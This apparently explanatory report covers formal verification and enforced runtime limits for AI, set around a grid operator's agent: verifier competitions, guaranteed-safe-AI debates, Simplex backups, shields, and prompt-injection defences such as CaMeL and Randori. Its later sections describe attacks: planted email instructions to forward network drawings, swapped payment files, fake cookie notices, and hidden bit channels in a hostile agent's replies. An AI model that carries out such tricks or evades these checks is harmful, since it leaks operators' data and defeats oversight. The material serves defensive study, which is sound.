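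The properties are also narrow. In a typical image problem, the property to be proved is that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a small amount. A proof covers one photograph and its near copies, and does not show that the original label was right. *Science of Safe AI* notes that in practice, images change because of rain, fog or alterations to the scene, which small independent changes to pixels do not represent well.

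The power-flow problems are closest to the operator's work. The network takes the loads on a grid and predicts the best generator settings. The verifier tries to prove that, as the loads vary around a known case, its predictions never violate the power balance or the limits on lines, generators and voltages by more than a tolerance. α,β-CROWN produced 62 proofs and six counterexamples. But the designers concede that the variations in load do not exactly follow physical laws. They also chose the tolerances partly by whether a simple search could easily find a violation. An operator would have to base them on what its equipment can withstand. For this job, the operator may do better to check each proposed setting with a conventional program.

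The sentence problems show how far such proofs are from covering an agent's emails. They concern small classifiers that decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting lists, and the verifier checked whether the classifier gives the same answer for every point in the box. It did not for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proof also does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, which may include some that nobody generated.

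### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs, so they have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. These figures include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, which are less dangerous than false proofs. To discourage both kinds of error, the organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one.

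False proofs are hard to spot when nobody knows the right answer. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method for these problems, or some of its proofs may be false, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems, and the designers of the transformer problems warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers, because most cases with known counterexamples had been removed.

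The network in the proof also differs from the network that runs on the computer. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the software and hardware. When an output is very close to a limit, rounding can decide whether the property holds. Some tools, including PyRAT when it runs on ordinary processors, account for rounding.

Ladner and colleagues name a better long-term safeguard, which is to require every verifier to output a proof that another program can check. People would then need to trust only the smaller program that checked the proof, not the large, complicated one that found it.

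### Language models

Some researchers have begun to apply these methods to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check on the whole of the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. The check tests whether the model would still predict the same next token if the numbers that represent the text changed very slightly. To eliminate unsound results, the researchers raised a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2, which cut the share of cases they could certify at one setting from 54 to 40 per cent. They then found no unsound results in 450 checks. This is encouraging, but they chose the multiplier because it passed tests, so it is only as reliable as those tests.

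Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers of the kind they use do not yet scale to a full language model, so they checked GPT-2 one layer at a time. They wanted to know whether the simplified networks that interpretability researchers use to explain a layer still match it when somebody replaces words with synonyms. They estimated each layer's range of inputs from examples instead of calculating it from the layers before, so the separate proofs do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

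They also found a more basic problem. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token in 21 per cent of cases. No verifier can prove that a model responds in the same way to sentences with the same meaning if it doesn't, so anyone who wants such a proof would first have to train a more consistent model.

Claims about every possible text are even harder to prove. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible texts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs may, in the worst case, have to try them all. Practical verification needs a set of inputs that can be described compactly in mathematics, such as commands that follow a fixed grammar. The operator could require its engineers to give instructions about generators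 in that form, but it cannot require this of everyone who sends it an email.

Even a much faster verifier would need a property to check. *Science of Safe AI* reports that verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical form. "Never send a harmful email" is such a property.

### What proof has achieved for ordinary software

The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that about 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification requires in every case. This rules out crashes and many common security flaws if the proof's assumptions hold. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to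 trust the compiler on some processors.

The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. It took around 20 person-years, including time spent developing reusable methods and tools, whereas designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. That much work makes sense for a small program on which everything else depends, but it would be very hard to justify for all the software in a control room.

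In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems designed to run on several computers at once, each with a proof of its central logic. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and other software, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

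In one of the systems, the proof assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice, but the real network sometimes did. The environment model was not a sound overapproximation because it omitted something that could happen. Leaving falling demand out of the reserve calculation is the same kind of mistake.

The study supports proof as a method, because the verified parts held up well. It also suggests that once the operator's engineers have proved that a control program keeps the generators within their limits, they should concentrate their testing on whether the program reads the sensors correctly, whether its commands reach the right generator, and what happens when a message arrives late or twice.

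### How far AI has reduced the work

AI systems can now write many proofs. In *vericoding*, a language model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports results for nine models on several sets of tasks in three languages for verified programming: Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually needs more of them written out.

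| Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| 782 existing Dafny programs that lack hints for the verifier | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| 157 specifications in Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| 157 specifications in Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| 4,006 programming problems in Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The tasks in the first row are the easiest kind, because the program already exists. For the 157 specifications, the researchers also tried adding a description in ordinary English. With the description, the share that at least one model solved fell slightly in Dafny and from 46.8 to 37.8 per cent in Verus.

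The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The tests have also become more realistic. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a benchmark called Dalek Bench, in which a model has to complete or repair proofs inside an existing software project. This is closer to the work on seL4 than separate exercises are. But these figures are all success rates, so they don't show how many of seL4's 20 person-years an AI system would save today.

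In the 2026 verification competition, two researchers entered Vibecheck, a verifier they had built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second, with 97 per cent of the winner's score and no incorrect answers in the main part of the competition. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, by contrast, took years of research to develop. The two researchers are experts who could draw on that work, so somebody without their knowledge might not have done as well.

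Writing proofs is an unusually good task for an AI system that people do not fully trust. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote them. Even if the model fails a thousand times before it succeeds, the successful proof is as good as any other. An essay arguing that a system is safe has no such check, and a reader might find it persuasive even if it is wrong.

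But the checker compares the program only with the specification. Suppose the operator's engineers specify only the two requirements mentioned earlier for a control program, the limit R and the one-second deadline. An AI system could satisfy both with a program that always returns "no change". The proof would be short and valid, but the program would do nothing while the grid failed in an ice storm that brought down several lines.

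The engineers could add a requirement that the program restore the balance of supply and demand. They would then have to decide how quickly and at what cost it should do so, and which customers should lose power first if the grid cannot serve them all. An AI system could help by proposing requirements, or by looking for programs that satisfy the current requirements but are useless. It could not settle whether a hospital should keep its power ahead of a water pumping station, because that depends on what people want the grid to do.

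Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole system rather than that of its AI component. It is hard to define exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but easy to state that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object. The operator can likewise specify voltages and line flows instead of the agent's reasoning. This makes the specification easier to write, but the environment model then has to include the rest of the grid.

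## Whether general-purpose AI can be given formal guarantees

Describing the rest of the grid mathematically is a large job, but engineers have done similar work for decades. Some researchers want to go much further and prove that even the most capable AI systems will keep the harm they do in the world within stated limits. Their argument has four steps:

1. Testing cannot give people the confidence that a dangerous system requires.
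2. A world model, a specification and a verifier can together give that confidence. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
3. AI will make these things affordable.
4. Powerful AI systems should therefore act on the world only through such a check.

The arithmetic of testing supports the opening claim, at least for harms that must almost never happen. Dalrymple and colleagues add that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This comparison is a good argument for theory, but not obviously for proof, because engineers only estimate a bridge's strength and add a margin in case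 they are wrong. Advocates of guarantees disagree about whether a good estimate is enough.

### The strong version

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI". They want computers to refuse any program without a proof that it meets the required specification. They also want dangerous devices to contain secure hardware that would check each action against a specification before the device carries it out.

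Their main example is a terrorist group that tries to use AI to make and spread a deadly virus. The design program would produce nothing without a proof that its output is safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof either, and the drones would not fly. Because a proof checker accepts only valid steps, the proofs could be trusted even if a hostile superintelligence wrote them.

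Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that AI safety requires formal proof. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every case the axioms allow has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so one could in principle list every state it can reach. That list is itself a proof of safety unless it includes an unsafe state, in which case the system can fail. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI system may find.

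The theorem shows that a proof exists for every safe finite system, but not that anyone can find it. Even a program with a 100-bit input has too many cases to list. A system that nobody has proved safe may still be safe, and the flaw in an unsafe one may be as hard for an attacker to find as for a verifier. Such a list would also cover only the computer's states, whereas the virus does its damage outside the computer. The theorem is a good reason to want proofs where people can get them, but it doesn't establish that all other safety measures will fail.

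### A version that accepts degrees

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, is less absolute. A system counts as *guaranteed safe AI* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. Where neither is possible, it may be an estimate of that limit that approaches the right value as the computer runs for longer. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that their method may not be the only route to such guarantees.

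They grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest grade | A grade in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, apart from what the training data imply | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
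| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a program that searches for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Most current testing is between grades 1 and 4 on the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs at least grade 8, at which the verifier can report after a finite time how much it has not yet covered.

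A system can score well on one scale and badly on another. The operator's voltage limiter needs no world model, because its proof holds whatever happens outside it, but its specification is a single narrow rule. A requirement that the agent never harm anyone would score much higher as a specification, if anyone could state it formally, but it would need a world model that includes people.

### Proofs about a model, harm in the world

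Critics object mostly to the world model. Their first point is that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for example, so they knew that certain bugs would not stop it, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one estimate the critics cite, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in a Mars mission.

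They also argue that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus will do would require simulating years of a human body's life. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, whereas a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need starting data, and nobody can measure a body in that detail. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

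In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a developer of software-testing tools, argues that proving a system safe relative to a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats matter and why.

Defenders reply that a sound overapproximation, which covers every possible outcome without predicting the exact one, is enough. For example, it might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This answers the demand for a complete simulation and complete starting data, because a model that allows for every possible starting point can be used without knowing the actual one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour, which nobody can predict accurately, by listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the verifier to check them all.

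They also point out that every safety measure depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can challenge them. That seems right, and it is an advantage over relying on a developer's unstated confidence. But making the beliefs explicit doesn't make them any truer, and Hatfield-Dodds could reply that people can write down their assumptions without proving anything from them.

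They also reply, less convincingly, that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But guaranteeing that there will be no blackout requires knowing every way one could be caused, and an AI system needs to know only one of them to cause a blackout. An AI system could therefore be dangerous long before anyone could build a model good enough to guarantee safety.

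### How long a guarantee lasts

Critics expect guarantees about the physical world to be approximate and to hold only for short periods. Defenders accept that this may be true but think short-term guarantees are still useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

A simple calculation shows what such a guarantee depends on. Suppose the agent adjusts the grid every five minutes. Let x be the difference between the voltage at some point and its nominal value, which must stay between −0.05 and 0.05. Each adjustment removes a fifth of the difference, and changes in supply and demand then add or subtract up to 0.01. If x is within its limits now, the largest it can be after the next step is

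0.8 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05

The voltage is therefore still within its limits, and the same calculation applies to every later step, so one line of arithmetic gives a guarantee with no time limit. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for the British research programme she directs, Ammann hopes to do something similar for systems controlled by neural networks. AI would search for a compact mathematical object that proves the system stable, and a small trusted program would check it.

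The guarantee lasts only as long as its assumption. If a storm changes the voltage by 0.03 in one step, x can reach 0.07. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the guaranteed probability of getting through a day safely is about 99.7 per cent. For a year, which has 105,120 steps, it falls to about 35 per cent. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

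Rerunning the same proof every morning would not improve the yearly figure. Short guarantees help if each one uses fresh information, such as the day's weather forecast, to make the assumption more reliable. They also help if a monitor detects a failing assumption in time to switch to a backup controller.

### The virus example

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether synthesised DNA can be proved safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

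One defender of formal guarantees suggests getting round this by testing whether a virus can enter human cells. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, which it does when one of its proteins interacts with a protein on the cell's surface. The test would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

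The example does refute the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do. It replaces a hopeless calculation with a large number of smaller ones, and it errs on the safe side. But the result is sound only if every one of those smaller calculations is. Suppose that a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 5,000 kinds of surface protein, which makes 150,000 pairs. If the chance that a pair is dangerous and the model misses it is as much as one in a million, the chance of missing something could be as high as

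150,000 × 0.000001 = 0.15

or 15 per cent. A program that usually predicts correctly how proteins bind would not be good enough.

The property also leaves out some kinds of harm. A toxin that harms people without infecting them would pass the test, as would a virus that killed only wheat. Critics also mention DNA inserted directly into a person's cells, which would not need a viral protein to get in. A defender could add a test for each of these threats, but would have to know that the list was complete.

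Dalrymple and colleagues propose two safeguards, only one of which requires a model of biology. The first is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It needs a list of forbidden sequences and a program that correctly checks sequences against it, and proving the program correct is ordinary software verification. The second is an AI system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of a harmful use stays below a set limit. This requires a model of how molecules cause disease, so the objections about biology apply to it in full. The synthesiser is much more achievable, but it gives no protection against a new pathogen that nobody has listed.

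### The grid agent's three jobs

Critics also complain that advocates say guarantees are necessary for advanced AI in general, but argue that they are feasible only by discussing closed, well-understood domains. Defenders largely accept this limit. They recommend the method for domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They do not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots.

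The generator settings fit this description. The power-flow equations are the world model, the limits are the specification, and a conventional program can check each proposal. The proof needn't cover the agent, because Dalrymple and colleagues require only that the verifier approve the output. This answers another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that even a small language model has far too many parameters for anyone to reason about. But the operator must still model how neighbouring operators might react, and if the model allows for any reaction, every setting may fail the check.

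The check can also limit what a hostile agent could hide in its answers. If the verifier proves that a solution is the only correct one, the agent can either give that solution or give none, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. However, the problem of choosing generator settings may have several acceptable solutions, so the operator would have to specify it tightly enough to leave only one.

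Control software is also a fairly closed domain. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified components in real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood attacks by expert testers. The operator would still have to decide what its software should do when sensors disagree.

The correspondence shows why defenders exclude chatbots. The operator could follow Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion and model a supplier as someone who might do any of a range of things. If the range includes sabotage, the verifier must reject an email giving the date of a line outage, because it leads to harm in at least one case. This model is sound, but the verifier would reject nearly every useful email for the same reason. If the operator leaves sabotage out, the model is unsound, because the verifier will approve emails that a saboteur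 could use.

The operator could instead restrict the agent to a menu of eight approved replies, such as accepting or declining a delivery date. This would limit hidden messages but not prevent them. Each choice could carry up to three bits, so 1,000 emails could carry 3,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph of text. The restriction would also make the language model much less useful.

This leaves a gap in the original argument. Defenders say the approach is meant for AI systems so capable that they may be unsafe to talk to, because they could exploit human psychology. Critics ask what a sound model of human psychology would look like, and nobody has one. Defenders respond by proposing containment, in which people would not talk to such a system and would receive only outputs that a verifier has approved, in domains where that is possible. They hope that many narrow applications would together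 cover a lot of valuable work, but they have not given the estimate critics want of how much.

### Whether AI will make it affordable

Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding* reports that language models' success rate at proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers could spread the work over many systems. Developers have to repeat thorough testing for each new model, but they could reuse a good specification and a good verifier.

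In newer results, language models are still much worse at writing specifications and proofs than ordinary code. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust. The best one solved 97.5 per cent when it only had to write ordinary code from a description. It wrote a correct specification for 57.2 per cent and a proof for 13.8 per cent, and completed the whole chain from description to verified program for 6.8 per cent. Later models will probably do better. But the errors in the specifications are more worrying than the missing proofs, because a proof checker cannot detect them.

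Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Neither benchmark measures the harder job of modelling the physical world, and critics doubt that AI will help much with that before the dangerous systems arrive. Defenders expect AI assistants to propose parts of a model and find cases where it fails, while human experts audit the result. AI already helps programmers in this way, but a programmer can usually run the code to see if it works. Checking whether a model of disease has left something out is much harder.

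Another plan avoids deploying neural networks at all. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using powerful networks to discover new algorithms and then having AI rewrite these as ordinary, verified code. He described a small demonstration in an earlier talk of the same title. His group trained a network to add binary numbers. A second program studied the network and wrote out its method in Python, and the researchers proved that this method adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

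Addition is an algorithm that people already knew and could specify exactly. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to put a larger share of what they know into code, but his only evidence is a comparison of humans with cats. His 2023 paper with Omohundro acknowledges that a system may need to be as intelligent as an AGI before it can do this, and that by then it may be too late. The alternative is for other AI systems to extract the knowledge through interpretability, which is much more ambitious than finding flaws, a task the *Singapore Consensus* still listed as a research goal.

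### Whether everyone would use the check

Even if formal guarantees were available and practical, they would help only if developers used them. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some developers would keep deploying neural networks. He also thinks a world of harmless tools would be unstable, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and having a short program carry out the answer.

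Tegmark and Omohundro's solution is hardware that runs only proven code, under worldwide standards. This would deal with both problems if nobody could obtain other hardware, which depends on politics as much as technology. People would also need to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Defenders propose cryptographic seals and chips that reveal tampering. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken some formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, and Ammann lists linking a proof to the right system among the problems her programme still has to solve.

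### What the main funder did

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, funds the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. Advocates of the approach ran the programme, including Dalrymple, who led it at first, and Ammann, one of his co-authors.

The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations would then help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks its outputs against such guarantees. Part of the money was for a team that would train specialised AI models to do the modelling and proving.

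ARIA cancelled the competition for that team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. He says confidence in the programme's vision is unchanged.

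Ammann's plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing models and checking proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient, with its first applications in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now run over the internet. The grid operator could use such a firewall whatever it decided about its agent.

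The cancellation is some evidence that AI will make proofs easier to produce, since people with a stake in the specialised models gave them up. But they based the decision on what they expected of general models, and had not yet shown that those models could do the work. The cancellation is not evidence about whether anyone can model a virus or a supplier.

The move to cybersecurity fits the critics' view that the method works best in closed domains, but ARIA gives other reasons for it, including the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks and how quickly researchers can learn from results in software. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

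The judgement about the gatekeeper weakens the original argument most, although it is about politics, because even a technically perfect check protects nobody from a developer who doesn't use it. Ammann also leaves open how much an unreliable AI can help, since people would have to examine its world models and specifications.

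## Limits that hold whatever the system does

A verified firewall, like the one considered for ARIA's programme, is an enforced limit. It would restrict what the agent can do to the grid without explaining the agent's behaviour.

Trained restraint gives much weaker protection. A model trained to refuse requests for the network drawings may refuse in every test, but the refusal comes from the same parameters as the rest of its behaviour, so it is just as hard to predict in novel conditions. An oddly worded request might get past it, and later training on something unrelated might weaken it. An agent whose account has no permission to open the drawings cannot open them, however the request is worded. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security standard that requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions. Trained restraint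 is still worth having because it can cover matters nobody can write a rule for, such as when to stop pressing a supplier.

### A backup that can always take over

Control engineers developed a particularly useful kind of enforced limit in the 1990s. In the Simplex design, an untrusted controller runs a machine only while a simple, verified backup could still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the definitions behind it. The design works as follows:

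1. Engineers list the limits that the machine must respect. A state that satisfies them all is *admissible*.
2. They build a backup controller and prove which admissible states are *recoverable*, meaning that the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on.
3. At every step, the untrusted controller proposes a command. A small verified program, the decision module, works out whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state after carrying it out.
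4. If it would, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes control.

Suppose one of the operator's generators must produce between 100 and 200 megawatts (MW) and can change its output by at most 10 MW in each five-minute step. A command takes one step to reach the turbine, so the change during the coming step is already fixed. Let P be the present output, c the change already under way and u the change that the agent now requests. The output will be P + c after one step and P + c + u after two. The backup always requests no change. The decision module therefore looks two steps ahead and accepts the agent's command only if

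100 ≤ P + c + u ≤ 200

Suppose that the output is 185 MW and an earlier command is already raising it by 10 MW:

| Agent's request | Output after one step | Output after two steps | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by 10 MW | 195 MW | 205 MW | Backup takes over and output stays at 195 MW |
| Raise by 5 MW | 195 MW | 200 MW | Accept |
| Lower by 10 MW | 195 MW | 185 MW | Accept |

A module that looked only one step ahead would accept the first request, because 195 MW is within the band. Five minutes later, the generator would be at 195 MW with another 10 MW on the way. That state is admissible but not recoverable, because no command could arrive in time to stop the output from reaching 205 MW.

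With the two-step check, the output never leaves the band. If the coming step ends within the band, the next one does too, either because the command passed the check or because the backup requested no change. The same argument applies at every later step. It doesn't depend on what the agent is like, so the limit holds whether the agent is highly capable, faulty or hostile.

A common but cruder method shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the machine could move before the backup takes effect. Here that is two steps of 10 MW, so the agent would have control only between 120 and 180 MW. The module would not need to examine the agent's commands, but the agent would lose 40 per cent of the band.

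The guarantee depends on the figures and on the checking program. If the generator breaks down, its output can fall to zero much faster than 10 MW per step, and no decision module can prevent that. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the decision module and the backup must both run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system and it crashes, the protection is lost.

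It can also be hard to verify a backup that is good enough to be useful. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace proving the backup safe in advance. In one of their case studies, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how such a system can always return to the last safe course it computed.

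All these designs need an accurate reading of the machine's state. A meter provides that for a generator, but a self-driving car first has to recognise pedestrians. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs a capable component with a simple, verifiable one for perception too.

### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a shield, placed between the learner and its surroundings. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets it choose and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

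One example is a hot-water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out, taking a tank at 94 litres to 100. The learner is still free to find out how to heat the water cheaply, so nobody has to specify the method.

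The researchers calculate the shield by modelling the system and its environment as opponents in a game. They assume the environment will make the worst move their model allows, and the shield permits only actions after which the system can still avoid every unsafe state. They prove that a shield built this way enforces the specification and forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation. Like any such proof, this one no longer applies if something happens that the model leaves out, such as a burst pipe letting in 5 litres per second.

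An agent trained with a shield may not learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. In one version of the method, when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent receives the reward for the safe action, so its best strategy may include choosing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training. A year without accidents would not show that the shield could be removed safely, because the agent might have relied on it every day.

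### Keeping instructions and data apart

An agent that reads email faces *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent was only supposed to read. A supplier's message might end with a request to forward the network drawings to another address. Filters that look for such text can miss new versions of it. The alternative is to build the agent so that the text it reads cannot determine which actions it takes.

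In 2023, Willison proposed a basic design called the dual-LLM pattern. One language model receives the operator's request and plans the actions, but never reads outside material. A second model reads that material but cannot take any action. If an engineer asks the agent to put a supplier's delivery date in the calendar, the planning model writes a short program that fetches the supplier's email, uses the reading model to extract the date and adds it to the calendar. The program contains no command to send anything, so a request hidden in the email to send something cannot be carried out.

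This protects the sequence of actions but not the information that passes through them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that if the plan includes writing an email based on calendar entries, an instruction planted in the calendar cannot add an action, but it can change what the email says. Private data can leak in the same way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the reading model quotes private notes in a reply that the system then sends as planned.

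CaMeL, a well-known system from 2025, therefore combines the pattern with labels that show where each piece of data came from and how private it is. A program outside the models checks the labels before each sensitive action. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, compared CaMeL with an agent of their own, Randori. They used 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what agents read, and ran each task three times. These are their results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

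| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without label checks | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with label checks | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| Randori with label checks | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points, so Randori may be no more useful than CaMeL without its checks. The evidence that CaMeL's checks reduce the number of completed tasks is stronger, because that number also fell to 18 with another model. Garby and colleagues cite a third system in which similar checks cut the number of tasks completed on another part of the benchmark from 15 to 8 out of 21.

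Randori avoids much of this loss in completed tasks by letting the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data before the data is read. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a file, the planning model can approve using the file's contents for the payment. For two other models, removing these approvals reduced the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26. But in both successful attacks, the attacker exploited such an approval by replacing the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent paid.

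The two systems also differ in what people have proved about them. Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's checks. One arises because CaMeL labels only the steps a program takes, so a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. They have a machine-checked proof that, in their own programming language, secret data cannot influence public results except through whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during the task.

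Another successor enforces permissions before the agent's code runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent must write its programs in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. The compiler tracks every permission to use files, the network or other outside resources, and forbids features that would let a program hide a permission.

The results depend heavily on the task and on what the researchers compare. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report that their system, FIDES, stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when suitable checks were on. With the checks off, practical attacks got through, and hiding data from the planning model meant that the system completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than a basic agent.

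Separating planning from reading is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, because what it should click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out every branch in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The design retained up to 57 per cent of frontier models' performance. Hidden text could not add an action to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could lead the agent down a branch already in the plan, to a website the attacker chose.

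### Asking for help when conditions look new

The operator could also have its agent stop and ask an engineer whenever it meets something unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when this can work. In the paper's model, an agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Any action may risk catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step.

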